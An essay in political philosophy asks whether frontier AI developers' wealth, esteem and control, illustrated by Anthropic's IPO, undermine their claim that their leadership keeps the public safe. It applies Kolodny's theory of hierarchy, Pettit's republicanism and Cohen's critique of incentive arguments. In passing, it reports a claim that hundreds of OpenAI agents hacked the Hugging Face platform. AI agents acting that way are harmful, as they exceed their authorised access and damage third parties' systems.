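# Whether Profit and Prestige for AI Developers Undermine the Safety Case for Their Power

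## The safety case for private control of frontier AI, and what its makers gain

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At the end of 2026, the most prominent are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these companies say that AI could do catastrophic harm, and that the public is safer with them leading AI development than with whoever would take their place. The safety justification for their power is the claim that a developer rightly controls frontier AI because its control makes the public safer than the alternatives would.

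Leading in AI also brings wealth. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Less than a month later the company sold shares to the public for the first time, and each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth about $20 billion. The founders of a company that says it must lead in AI for everyone's sake have thus become billionaires by leading. People disagree about whether and how this wealth counts against the company's claim.

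### The argument in the developers' words

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that kept a nonprofit foundation in control of a for-profit company. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that development of the technology must reflect "the world's collective interests". He also wrote that the mission and commercial success "advance together". The foundation held shares worth about $130 billion, so the better the company does, the more the foundation can spend on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks.

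Anthropic similarly gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before offering shares to the public. Like OpenAI's for-profit arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

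Put together from statements like these, the safety justification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Who leads when it arrives will affect how things go for everyone.
3. We are more careful than the developers who would probably lead in our place.
4. So our control of frontier AI makes people safer than the alternatives would, and we are right to hold it.

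In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could be only a year or two away. He bases this forecast on the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks, but allows that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines. He also thinks nobody could stop its development, because the method for building it is simple and authoritarian states would continue even if every company in the democracies slowed down.

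Even if he is right that the world will build powerful AI, it might not do so as soon without Anthropic. Each leading developer is one of the competitors that the others cite as a reason they cannot slow down, so the developers are partly responsible for making powerful AI inevitable.

OpenAI's founders believed early on that it matters who leads in AI. In 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind. They said it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, opens with this email. If a great deal depends on who leads, AI developers have reason to want a careful leader, but just as much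 reason to worry about any leader whom nobody can check, including themselves.

The safety case depends mainly on the claim that a developer is more careful than its competitors. This claim came up in 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety policy and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's reasoning, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* summarises it, is that a company that pauses alone leaves the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections. According to the same essay, the research centre GovAI largely agreed but added a warning, because many other companies had modelled their own safety frameworks on Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz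 found the same stance in the company's share prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow the frontier by itself, and its core business plan is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

All of this is comparative, and a company can be more careful than its rivals without being careful enough. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026, thinks that competition drives every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) says it was partly luck that Anthropic had had no incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If that is right, Anthropic's better record is weaker evidence of greater care than it seems. Anthropic may still be more careful than the others,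 and Benton does not claim otherwise.

The conclusion also depends on which alternatives one compares. Kaplan defends Anthropic by comparing it with its present rivals, but not with a public laboratory, an enforced agreement among states, or the same company run by the same people for ordinary salaries. None of the three premises concerns pay, so even if they were all true and Anthropic's lead were beneficial, it would still be an open question why its leaders should get $20 billion each for it.

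### Money, esteem and control

The Anthropic offering was the largest in history and left the company worth more than a trillion dollars. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and that on 19 November the price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives a value of $1.27 trillion at the same closing price. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares and the lower about 13 billion, so the two must have counted different sets of shares.

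Most of the cash went to Anthropic. When it priced the offering, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was selling about 956 million shares and existing holders were selling 23.6 million. The founders' wealth is mainly in the shares they kept. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares, for some $280 million, and still owned between 237 and 241 million. Together, those sales account for all the shares sold by existing holders. At the offer price, 240 million shares are worth $19.9 billion. This is paper wealth, and the share price had slipped to $85 by the following afternoon. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The pledge is not legally binding, but if they kept it in full, each would have about $4 billion left.

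Anthropic's investors and staff gained too. Amazon and Google, which had invested earlier, held stakes worth about $316 billion in total, more than twice the seven founders' combined holdings. The staff, who numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, had options and other stock awards that Cameron values at close to $250 billion at the offer price. One outside estimate is that nearly every employee is a millionaire and about 600 early employees are worth over $100 million each. The employees may matter more to the safety case than the investors, because they are best placed to notice that the company is taking too great a risk, and most of them now own part of it.

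AI developers gain considerable esteem as well as money. In late September 2026, Amodei stood outside the West Wing of the White House with President Trump and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at a press briefing after a meeting on AI. A photograph of them appears at the top of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic regards Amodei's reputation as a business asset, and Nolan found it listed among the risk factors in the company's filing.

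A company also gains from a reputation for caution. On the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a protest against Anthropic's image. It signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build the systems it warns about. Other signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They object to how the company uses the safety justification, as well as to its premises. A company benefits when customers and recruits believe it is careful, whether or not it is, so its own claim to be careful gives outsiders little evidence that it is. A company can also lose such a reputation, and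 *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late November Anthropic was losing some of the early allies in the AI safety movement who had helped to create its own.

Control differs from money and esteem because it is what the safety case defends. Founders could conceivably lead the field without wealth or fame, but not without the power that leading brings. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold a single share that lets them together cast 50.1% of the votes on most questions that go to shareholders, though a trust of outsiders elects most of the board. They also have practical power, which would be far greater if Amodei's forecast of powerful AI came true, because someone would direct what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

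### Why unequal power needs a justification

Even if a developer's lead makes everyone safer, there may be reason to ask for a further defence of its power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people object to standing below someone else in a social hierarchy, and that this objection, which he calls a claim against inferiority, is distinct from any complaint about getting too little or having one's rights violated. His central case is the state. Most people think that even a just state, which treats its citizens fairly and leaves them all better off, owes them some account of its right to rule. Kolodny thinks they would still want that account from a state that never used force. On his view, they are troubled that a state has vast, inescapable power over them, and that it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

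Not every inequality of power is objectionable in this way. Kolodny attributes the difference to tempering factors, which are features of an unequal relation that make it less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. In a review titled *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) sorts these factors into two groups. The first group limits the inequality itself. The power may cover only a narrow matter or hold only in one setting, or the weaker party may be able to leave without loss. A baker has power over the price of their bread, for example, but customers can go to another shop. Where such limits are missing, as they are with a state, the hierarchy needs factors from the second group. It may serve reasons that do not depend on whose interests are at stake, which Kolodny calls Impersonal Justification. Those in charge may have no more discretion than these reasons call for. Or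 everyone under the power may have an equal chance to influence how those in charge use it.

Kolodny's main subject is the state, and most companies look more like the baker. Anthropic's customers can buy from a competitor, and its employees can resign. But a developer that invokes the safety justification cannot rely much on that comparison, because it has told the public that its technology could endanger people everywhere. Someone who has never used Claude cannot opt out of a catastrophe that it causes. People also lack equal influence. The founders' votes outweigh those of all the other shareholders on most matters, and the public has no vote. The remaining defense is to appeal to reasons that are not the developer's own, as the safety justification does. The founders' gains might damage that justification, because people who say they hold power for others' sake invite a closer look at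 what they get out of it.

Sharp finds much of Kolodny's theory compelling but points out that Kolodny never says which human interest a claim against inferiority protects, although he can say this about claims to be better off. Sharp also doesn't find it obvious why having less power than others and receiving less regard than others should be two forms of the same wrong. A reader who shares these doubts might think hierarchy is bad only because of its effects, such as oppression or damaged self-worth. On that view, a developer's power would still need a defence because its misuse could do great harm, but the founders' wealth would matter only if it made misuse more likely or did some other harm. Kolodny's theory matters most when a developer has told the truth and behaved well, and someone still objects to its founders' fortune.

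That case raises the question of whether private gain defeats the safety justification outright. Suppose Anthropic is as careful as it says and its lead makes the world safer. Would its power be easier to accept if the founders had made no money from it, or is their fortune a harmless by-product of a service to everyone?

Even if developers' gains leave the safety case intact in principle, they could make it very hard for outsiders to believe. People with $20 billion in a company are telling the public that the company should lead. They may be sincere, and they may be right, but outsiders can't simply assume so. They have to ask how much to trust the developers' word, and how far the stake has coloured the developers' own view of the risks.

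This leaves the question of whether institutions can remove the problem by capping profits, giving the final say to trustees with no stake in the company, or committing the money to others. The answer may differ for money and for control. Lichtenberg points out that a co-founder of Anthropic could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

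## What makes a justification impersonal

Whether the founders' fortune defeats the safety justification depends on what kind of reason can justify one person's power over another. Kolodny answers that question in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, where he extends the argument of *The Pecking Order* from the state to the firm. His examples are corrupt officials and overbearing bosses. He never mentions AI there, so any conclusion about frontier developers applies his theory to a case he did not discuss.

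### Reasons in which "my" adds no weight

An impersonal reason keeps its full weight when "someone's" replaces "my". In Kolodny's view, personal reasons are also real reasons, and people may often act on them. A parent who doesn't help a neighbour's child because their own child needs them has usually done the neighbour no wrong. But the parent cannot justify having power over the neighbour by saying that it helps their own child. The benefit to a child may count towards a justification, but the fact that the child is theirs adds nothing.

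Kolodny accepts that everybody's reason to favour their own projects is a general one, but thinks it is still the wrong kind of reason. Every project is someone's, so a reason that rests only on that fact cannot favour a founder's project over anybody else's.

Kolodny thinks the main impersonal reasons are reasons to promote the public interest, by which he means improving everyone's situation as far as fairness to others allows. Powerful people's interests still count on this view, as much as anyone else's. If a founder would be happier running the company, that happiness is part of everyone's good, but it counts only as one person's happiness.

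From these reasons he builds the tempering factor that he calls Impersonal Justification. The unequal power must first amount to an office, which means that it consists in someone's making certain decisions, by certain procedures, with certain implications for other people. The office must then pass two comparisons. It must serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative, and it must serve them better than any alternative without a similar inequality of power. Let V stand for how well an arrangement serves impersonal reasons, h for the hierarchy in question, a for any alternative, and e for any alternative without a similar inequality. The office passes only if:

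V(h) ≥ V(a) for every a, and V(h) > V(e) for every e.

An office can therefore pass if another hierarchy would do equally well, but it fails if a more equal arrangement would. Kolodny adds that the comparison holds "against the relevant background", so much can depend on what one treats as fixed.

Another tempering factor, Least Discretion, applies once people hold an office. They should exercise only as much discretion as serves the reasons that justify the office. If they could do the job just as well without deciding some matter at will, they should not decide it at will.

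These conditions make hierarchy less objectionable because claims against inferiority are claims against other people. Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether someone is the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble. By the same reasoning, nobody is inferior to Anthropic. The worry is about being inferior to Amodei and the other people who decide what Anthropic does. If their power exists only for impersonal reasons, and they use no more discretion than those reasons require, then their own will plays little part in it, and people are subject more to the office than to the person who holds it.

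### The bribe, the nephew and the car

The separation of office from person explains why officials have stricter duties than the rest of us. Suppose a state official, Grafton, must choose between a good policy and a great one, and someone offers Grafton a bribe to choose the good one. Private citizens often pass up a chance to do more good because it would cost them income, and few people think they are obliged to take it. Choosing the great policy would also cost Grafton money, yet hardly anyone thinks that losing the bribe excuses choosing the lesser policy. Both cases set the public interest against money, so that conflict alone can't explain why Grafton's duty is stricter.

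Kolodny finds it in Impersonal Justification. An office serves the public less well if its holder may trade the public interest for income, so an office with that permission fails the first comparison. Grafton therefore has a Duty to Execute, a duty to decide as the purpose of the office requires, even at a personal loss. A boss has the same duty. In Kolodny's Nepotistic Promotion case, a boss promotes a nephew over an employee who would do the job far better. Wanting to help a nephew may be decent in itself, but it gives the boss no reason to use the office that way.

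In Car Wash, a boss has good enough business reasons either to fire an employee or to keep him, so either decision would be permissible. The boss tells the employee to wash the boss's car or lose his job. Most people would think the boss has wronged him, even though the offer seems to leave him better off than if the boss had simply fired him. Kolodny argues that the decision is permissible but the reason for it is not. The boss could run the business just as well without caring who washes the car, so deciding on that basis uses more discretion than his office requires. Least Discretion thus gives rise to a Duty to Exclude, a duty not to decide for improper reasons such as private gain. Grafton would breach this duty by taking a bribe to settle a genuine tie, even though the public loses nothing.

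Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, disputes this reading of Car Wash. She compares the boss to a mugger who demands your money or your life, because before the threat the employee could keep his job without washing anything. Kolodny (2025), replying to critics in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, says he fears that she misrepresents the example. They seem to use different baselines. Icardi's is what the employee had before the threat, and Kolodny's is what the employee was entitled to, which by stipulation did not include the job. The boss acted for an improper reason on either baseline, so the dispute does not undermine the Duty to Exclude.

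### Why firms have bosses

Kolodny draws on economics to explain why firms have bosses, which he needs to do before he can say which reasons are proper for a boss. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that some kinds of production would cost too much to organise as a series of separate market deals. No contract can list everything a worker may need to do, so the worker agrees to follow directions within limits and the boss decides the rest. Oliver Williamson added that people who invest in skills or equipment with little value elsewhere become vulnerable if the other side renegotiates, and that a boss can settle such disputes. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that somebody has to monitor teamwork when it is hard to tell who contributed what. In all three accounts, having a boss makes production more efficient. Greater efficiency can benefit everyone, so it is an impersonal reason for the boss's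 power.

But the firm's productivity is not the final standard. Kolodny suggests, for example, that it may be unfair to ask a worker to risk injury or death to get slightly cheaper fish to market. A boss who gives workers' safety too little weight breaches the Duty to Execute even with a business reason, although Kolodny admits that such breaches are harder to establish than plain nepotism. He is also unsure how far the test extends. It seems less objectionable for a small business owner to hire family first, and he leaves open why.

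A frontier developer can use this theory to justify ordinary managerial power over its staff. The theory does much less to justify decisions that expose the rest of the world to a catastrophe, because cheaper AI services would be a poor reason to run that risk. The developer needs the safety justification for those decisions, so they should be judged by how well they serve the public's safety.

### Where gain enters a developer's case

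Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the founders hold the model back for three months because of the danger. Customers take the delay as a sign of care, the share price rises, and each founder becomes a billion dollars richer. The founders have gained from using their power, but the gain played no part in their decision or in the case for letting them make it. A gain that is only a by-product does not defeat the justification for their power.

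One possible objection is that the first comparison covers *any* alternative, and the same company might do more good if the founders' billions went to hospitals. That could be a sound complaint about their pay, though it would fail if a developer needed to offer such returns to attract capital and talent, which is a separate dispute. But Kolodny defines an office by its decisions, procedures and implications for others. The founders' power could therefore be justified even if their fortune is not, just as a state can overpay a judge without giving the judge too much power. Trust law is stricter than Kolodny here, since it generally forbids trustees to profit from their position even when they have decided well.

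Now suppose the founders could hand their controlling vote to an independent board that would make slightly safer decisions, but they keep the vote. They say that they took the early risks, that the company is their life's work, and that losing it would be painful. All this may be true, and it might be a reason to thank or compensate them, but it cannot justify their control because it uses their own gain as a premise. If we replace "our life's work" with "someone's life's work", the argument carries almost no weight against the board's safer decisions.

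The safety justification needs the same check, because one of its premises is that *we* are more careful than the developers who would lead in our place. If "we" stands for any company with certain safeguards and a certain record, the premise is impersonal and would favour a rival with better safeguards and a better record. If the founders would still want to lead after learning that a rival was more careful, their case was partly personal. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 email to Musk does fairly well by this standard, because they worried about unchecked power in their ally's hands as well as their rival's.

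A decision made for private gain can also breach a duty when it harms nobody. Suppose a company could release a model in November or December, and the two dates are equally good for the public. The chief executive picks November to raise the share price before selling some of their own shares. As in Car Wash, the decision is permissible but the reason is improper, so the executive breaches the Duty to Exclude. If November had been the riskier date, the executive would also have breached the Duty to Execute. Picking November to pay for safety research would breach neither duty, provided the research was worth it to the public.

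Such cases may be common in AI, where thin evidence about risk often leaves several defensible choices. They are also hard for outsiders to judge, because whatever raises the company's revenue tends to raise the value of the executive's shares. An executive acting on the proper reason will usually choose the same date as one acting on the improper reason.

A justification can fail even if the motives behind it are pure. Suppose the founders have given away all their shares but still control the leading developer, and the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 2%. The chance would be 5% if their main rival led instead, and 2% if the leader were a joint laboratory answerable to voters in several countries. The founders' control fails the second comparison because it is no safer than the joint laboratory, where power would be less unequal. It would pass if the joint laboratory's risk were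 3%.

A developer may answer, as Kaplan did in defending Anthropic, that no such laboratory exists and that the fair comparison is with its real competitors. Kolodny's phrase about the relevant background gives this answer some support, but a developer cannot simply treat the race as background while helping to keep it going. Kolodny discusses a similar problem among employers. If a boss must order unsafe work or go out of business, workers may do better to complain to someone who can impose safety standards on the whole trade, such as the state. By analogy, competition might excuse a developer for not stopping alone, but it would not excuse opposing rules that would bind its rivals too.

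An unequal arrangement may also be neither justified nor intolerable. *Equality efficiency and hierarchy in the workplace* argues that workplace hierarchy can be tolerable despite being unjustified. Someone could say the same of a developer's lead while a more equal arrangement is possible but not yet in place.

### Whether a self-appointed company holds an office

All of this assumes that a developer's leaders hold an office, although nobody appointed them to look after the world's safety. Accounts of corruption often start from something like an appointment. The political theorist Emanuela Ceva and a co-author describe corruption in public institutions as the use of power entrusted to an office against the mandate of that office. Schmidtz, in *An Anatomy of Corruption*, similarly describes people who are given discretion to fulfil a duty to act for someone else, and then use it for a personal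 agenda. The public never entrusted Anthropic's founders with such a duty. The founders could say that they own part of a business and that owners may run a business for gain.

Kolodny's definition of an office does not require an appointment, though. He quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who said that an employer "occupies what is really a public office". Tawney was talking about power over employees, whereas a developer doesn't give the public orders. But Kolodny's account also covers the power to withhold goods from people or to shape their environment, and the companies that decide which AI systems the world will live with have a good deal of both. He would add that a firm's power is less objectionable than a state's as long as it is subject to democratic law, and so not final. How reassuring this is depends on whether lawmakers can keep up with the developers.

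The lack of fixed procedures may be a more serious problem than the lack of an appointment. An office consists partly in its procedures, and if leaders can change these whenever they like, little separates the office from the people in it. Anthropic wrote the safety policy that was meant to restrain it, and revised that policy itself in 2026. Kolodny's theory does not rule out such changes, since impersonal reasons might favour them, but it counts against leaders keeping more freedom to make them than the public's safety requires.

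Developers also cannot easily escape these duties by saying that they are only owners. If ownership justifies their power, they do not need the safety justification and should stop relying on it. Developers who do rely on it are telling the public that their power has a purpose beyond their own gain, and it is reasonable to hold them to that purpose.

### Power that nobody can check

Many people will find Kolodny's view too lenient in one respect. Suppose a developer's leaders pass the comparative test and always use their power as its purpose requires, but nobody could stop them if they did otherwise. Kolodny would not call this an objectionable hierarchy. Philosophical republicans would object to it because they hold that being free means not living at another's mercy.

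Philip Pettit is the best-known republican of this kind. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will in their basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in their society. For example, an employer might be able to fire people for their political opinions but let them speak freely at election time. Because the employees depend on the employer's permission, for Pettit they are not free. He would presumably also say that a developer dominates people if its power lets its leaders threaten their basic liberties unchecked, however conscientious those leaders are.

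Kolodny objects that domination of this kind would be inescapable. Everyone else in the world, including any institution that might protect you, could join forces and interfere with you. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, then everybody is always dominated. He thinks republicans have misread their own example of the master who spares a slave "only because it pleases him". In Kolodny's view, we are indignant because the master is using his power for a reason that could not justify it, which already breaches the Duty to Exclude. Republicans instead attribute our indignation to what the master might do in another mood.

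Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* such an agent will one day exist. An employer who can fire you for your opinions has that power today, even if they never use it, whereas a worldwide conspiracy against you does not exist and so has no power over anyone. I think this answers the charge that domination is inescapable, and it matters for AI because the leaders of a frontier developer are clearly an existing agent.

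Pettit's other main example is less convincing. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's theory, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her, since Kolodny ties inferiority to how people exercise, welcome or submit to power. But Torvald's power would still fail Impersonal Justification. A marriage of equals would serve everyone at least as well, so his goodwill could not justify his legal position.

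The objection has more force against a power that passes the test. Pettit points out that conditions such as Impersonal Justification could be either constraints that other people impose on officials or ideals that officials are morally bound to follow. He finds signs that Kolodny sees them as ideals. If so, people may be able to rely only on the conscience of those in power.

In practice the two views often agree. An outside body that could overrule a developer's founders would make their power less unequal. If the public would be just as safe with that body, Kolodny's second comparison counts against leaving the founders unchecked. He and Pettit disagree when a check would make people less safe, for example by delaying an urgent decision. Kolodny could then accept the unchecked power, while Pettit would still see domination. Even a reader who sides with Kolodny has a practical reason to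 want checks, because outsiders can learn who is able to overrule the founders much more easily than why the founders made a decision.

### One office or the whole industry

A different worry is that Kolodny's test is too narrow. Valliere (2025), in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a doctoral dissertation defending anarchism, accepts that factors such as Impersonal Justification are needed to make an office acceptable, but objects that they fix individual offices and not the larger structures those offices belong to, such as capitalism. For instance, a worker can leave one employer but will usually need to find another.

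Each frontier AI developer can defend its lead by comparing itself with the others. If several of them are about equally careful, each might pass a test that treats its competitors as fixed, even though everyone would be safer if none of them were racing. To avoid this result, the test must also compare the industry as a whole with other ways of developing AI.

Kolodny's theory gives him some grounds for objecting to the structure of an industry. Another critic, Sofia Alexandratos, argued that his tempering factors leave out the social frameworks in which people deal with one another. Kolodny answered that if some people have more influence over those frameworks than others, or gain more power or regard from them, his theory already allows for a complaint. The remedy is to share the influence equally or to change the frameworks. But this answer also concedes that reforming the offices within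 each company may not be enough.

Valliere also notes that the second comparison is demanding. Kolodny requires an office to do better than *any* alternative without a similar inequality, and Valliere calls this "a fairly explosive stipulation" because it puts the burden of proof on whoever defends a hierarchy. People often defend the state by saying that it works better than anything else would, though they have little idea how well the untried alternatives would work. Developers who say that nobody else could lead as safely are in a similar position. But if nobody knows how a joint laboratory would perform, critics don't know that it would be as safe, and a failed experiment could do great harm. Pointing this out doesn't meet the developers' burden of proof, but it does show that critics have yet to establish that a better arrangement exists.

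Valliere also doubts that anyone can separate an office from its occupant as cleanly as Kolodny wants. People form habits in a job and come to identify with it, and organisations tend to expand their missions, so officials lose track of how much discretion they need. This seems especially likely for founders, who wrote much of their own job description. This problem makes Least Discretion harder to follow, but it does not show that the standard is wrong.

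### What depends on the foundations

Sharp raises a more basic doubt by asking why anyone should accept claims against inferiority at all. Kolodny names no interest that these claims protect. Sharp thinks that someone who finds no deeper justification for them might reasonably revise the everyday convictions Kolodny starts from, rather than accept a new basic value to explain those convictions.

Kolodny (2024) describes the case for his view as cumulative. He asks readers who doubt that non-inferiority is a value in its own right to consider the range of convictions it would explain before they decide. This is a fair request, but some of his examples support the theory more than others. Nepotistic Promotion supports it less than Car Wash does, because the better candidate and the firm's customers lose something when the nephew gets the job. Car Wash is harder to explain without inferiority,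 since the boss leaves the employee no worse off than he was entitled to be. A reader who is not troubled by Car Wash therefore has much less reason to accept the theory.

Rejecting it would change only some of the verdicts on developers. A gain that is a mere by-product would still be harmless, and the founders' attachment to their life's work would still not be evidence that their control makes anyone safer. But it would no longer be wrong in itself for an executive to let their own share sale settle a choice between two equally safe release dates, though people would have reason to worry about the next decision, when the dates might not be equally safe. There would also no longer be an automatic reason to prefer a joint laboratory that was exactly as safe as the founders. Preferring it would require arguing that concentrated power tends to do harm over time, which is a claim about consequences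 that evidence could support or undermine.

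## When the gain is said to be a necessary incentive

A gain that is only a by-product of careful leadership does not defeat the case for a developer's power. Developers can also make a bolder claim, that the gain is what makes careful leadership possible. OpenAI gave a reason of this kind when it took on investors in 2019. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The public is safer with a careful developer at the frontier.
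2. To stay there, a developer needs a great deal of capital and some of the world's most sought-after researchers, and it can get them only by offering large returns.
3. So the large returns make the public safer, which is an impersonal reason to allow them.

This is a better defence of the founders' wealth than an appeal to their life's work, because it would equally support anyone else's wealth that had the same effect. But the second premise is partly a prediction about what investors, employees and founders would do if they stood to gain less, and some of them are making the prediction. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that even if such a premise is true, it justifies nothing when it comes from the people whose choices make it true.

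### The kidnapper's argument

In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of such cuts said that talented people would work harder if they kept more of their pay, and that this would make the poor better off. The liberal philosopher John Rawls rejected most defences of inequality but was sympathetic to this one, because his difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off members of society. In his lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen (1991) accepted the principle and did not dispute the economics, but asked how the argument would sound if a rich person put it to a poor one. The lecture reappears almost unchanged in his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (*Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, 2009).

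Cohen starts with the example of a kidnapping. A friend might tell the child's parents that children should be with their parents, that this kidnapper will not return the child unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. There may be reasons not to, such as encouraging more kidnappings, but this is often good advice. If the kidnapper gives the parents the same argument, it is just as sound, but he should be ashamed to make it. The child will stay away from its parents only because he has decided so, and he cannot justify that decision.

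Cohen draws an "interpersonal test" from this. An argument for a policy passes if it would still justify the policy when any member of society presented it to any other member. It fails if some speaker would face a demand for justification that they could not meet, even if a different speaker would not face that demand. When British academics argued for higher university pay, Cohen noticed that many who were tempted to leave the country said "Academics will go abroad" rather than "We'll go abroad". Using the third person let them avoid the question of whether they ought to go.

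The rich face a similar question about the tax cut. A poor person can ask them why they would work less at a 60% tax rate, since they would still be much better off than the poor if they worked just as hard. The rich can't answer that the inequality is necessary, because their own choice to work less makes it necessary.

Cohen allows for some exceptions. A few people may be unable to work as hard for less, though he thinks this is mostly a matter of habit and expectation. Some jobs are so gruelling that high pay only makes up for the burden. Some people are bluffing and would work just as hard after a tax rise, so the premise that they need the incentive is false. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that incentives might produce efforts that people cannot make at will, as some runners need a competitor to reach their best times. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled this out, but added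 that such a runner wants to perform well, which is a different motive from wanting money.

The test applies only to what Cohen calls the "naked" incentive argument, which makes no claim about what the rich deserve or own. A founder who says "I built this company, so the shares are mine" might have a good answer to the poor person's question. But that is a claim about ownership, and it does not show that the founder's shares make anyone safer.

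### Investors, employees and founders

Cohen was writing about well-paid professionals and the poor, and he expressly set aside returns on invested capital. But the developers' second premise has the same form as the defence of Lawson's tax cut, with public safety in place of the poor's income. Whether someone can honestly rely on such a premise depends on how far their own choices make it true.

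A developer's leaders can use the incentive argument when they talk about outside investors. They cannot make a pension fund accept low returns, so they are closer to the parents than to the kidnapper when they say that investors will not pay for safety research without the prospect of profit. The fund's manager may not have much choice either, because the money is other people's retirement savings. A rich individual has more freedom, and one who claimed to be investing for humanity's sake would find it awkward to explain why they insisted on a huge profit. An investor who simply wants a good return makes no such claim and so has no such explaining to do.

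Large returns to investors are also less excessive than they look in hindsight, and may be no more than was needed to attract the investment. Suppose investors could double their money elsewhere, and think an AI start-up has a one in twenty chance of succeeding. They would need to make forty times their money if it succeeds just to do as well on average.

An AI company can truthfully say that its best researchers would leave for a rival that paid more. But a researcher who says this about themselves has to explain why they would leave, particularly if they believe that their work reduces the risk of a catastrophe. They may reply that the company would survive without them. Cohen answers this with the example of a large band of kidnappers holding a child for ransom. Each kidnapper could truthfully say that the child would remain captive if he alone changed his mind, but that would not justify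 his part in the demand.

At the offer price, the stock awards of Anthropic's staff come to roughly $47 million per employee. Nobody needs that much to do the work, or to make up for its strains. But most of the staff probably never insisted on it. Those who took options when the company was small were gambling, much as the investors were, and their awards grew because the share price rose. This makes Cohen's criticism less apt for early employees, but it also weakens the incentive argument. A smaller payoff might have attracted the same people, and the size of the eventual payoff does not show whether it would have.

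The argument is weakest for the founders, because they decide for themselves what they would accept to run the company. If they say they would not lead a careful developer without the chance of making $20 billion each, the public can ask why not, given how much they say is at stake. Someone who believes their leadership could help prevent a catastrophe already has an excellent reason to do it for a salary. If the founders would do it for a salary, that is to their credit, but their fortunes were never a necessary incentive. If Anthropic's founders mean their pledge to give away 80% of their stock, they would presumably have been willing to work for the other 20%.

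The founders could reply that the choice isn't theirs, because investors want them to own a large stake so that they have a reason to make the company valuable. That would explain why they hold shares, but not why they need to keep the proceeds. A founder who had promised the money to a malaria charity would also have a reason to want a high share price.

### When every rival says that someone worse will build it

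The developers' first premise usually rests on the claim that if they don't build powerful AI, someone worse will. In one respect this is much better than the kidnapper's argument. Anthropic does not decide what OpenAI or Google will do, so its leaders can treat their rivals' plans as given. But those rivals can say the same about Anthropic.

Cohen gives an example in which Moscow's generals tell the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement that bloodshed is bad, that the army will intervene if they persist, and that they should therefore give up. The Lithuanians can answer that they will persist even if the army intervenes, so the generals should give up. Each side treats its own intention as fixed and asks the other to change. AI developers tend to do the reverse. Each treats the others' intentions as fixed and its own as a response to them. In both cases the speakers avoid having to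 justify what they themselves intend to do.

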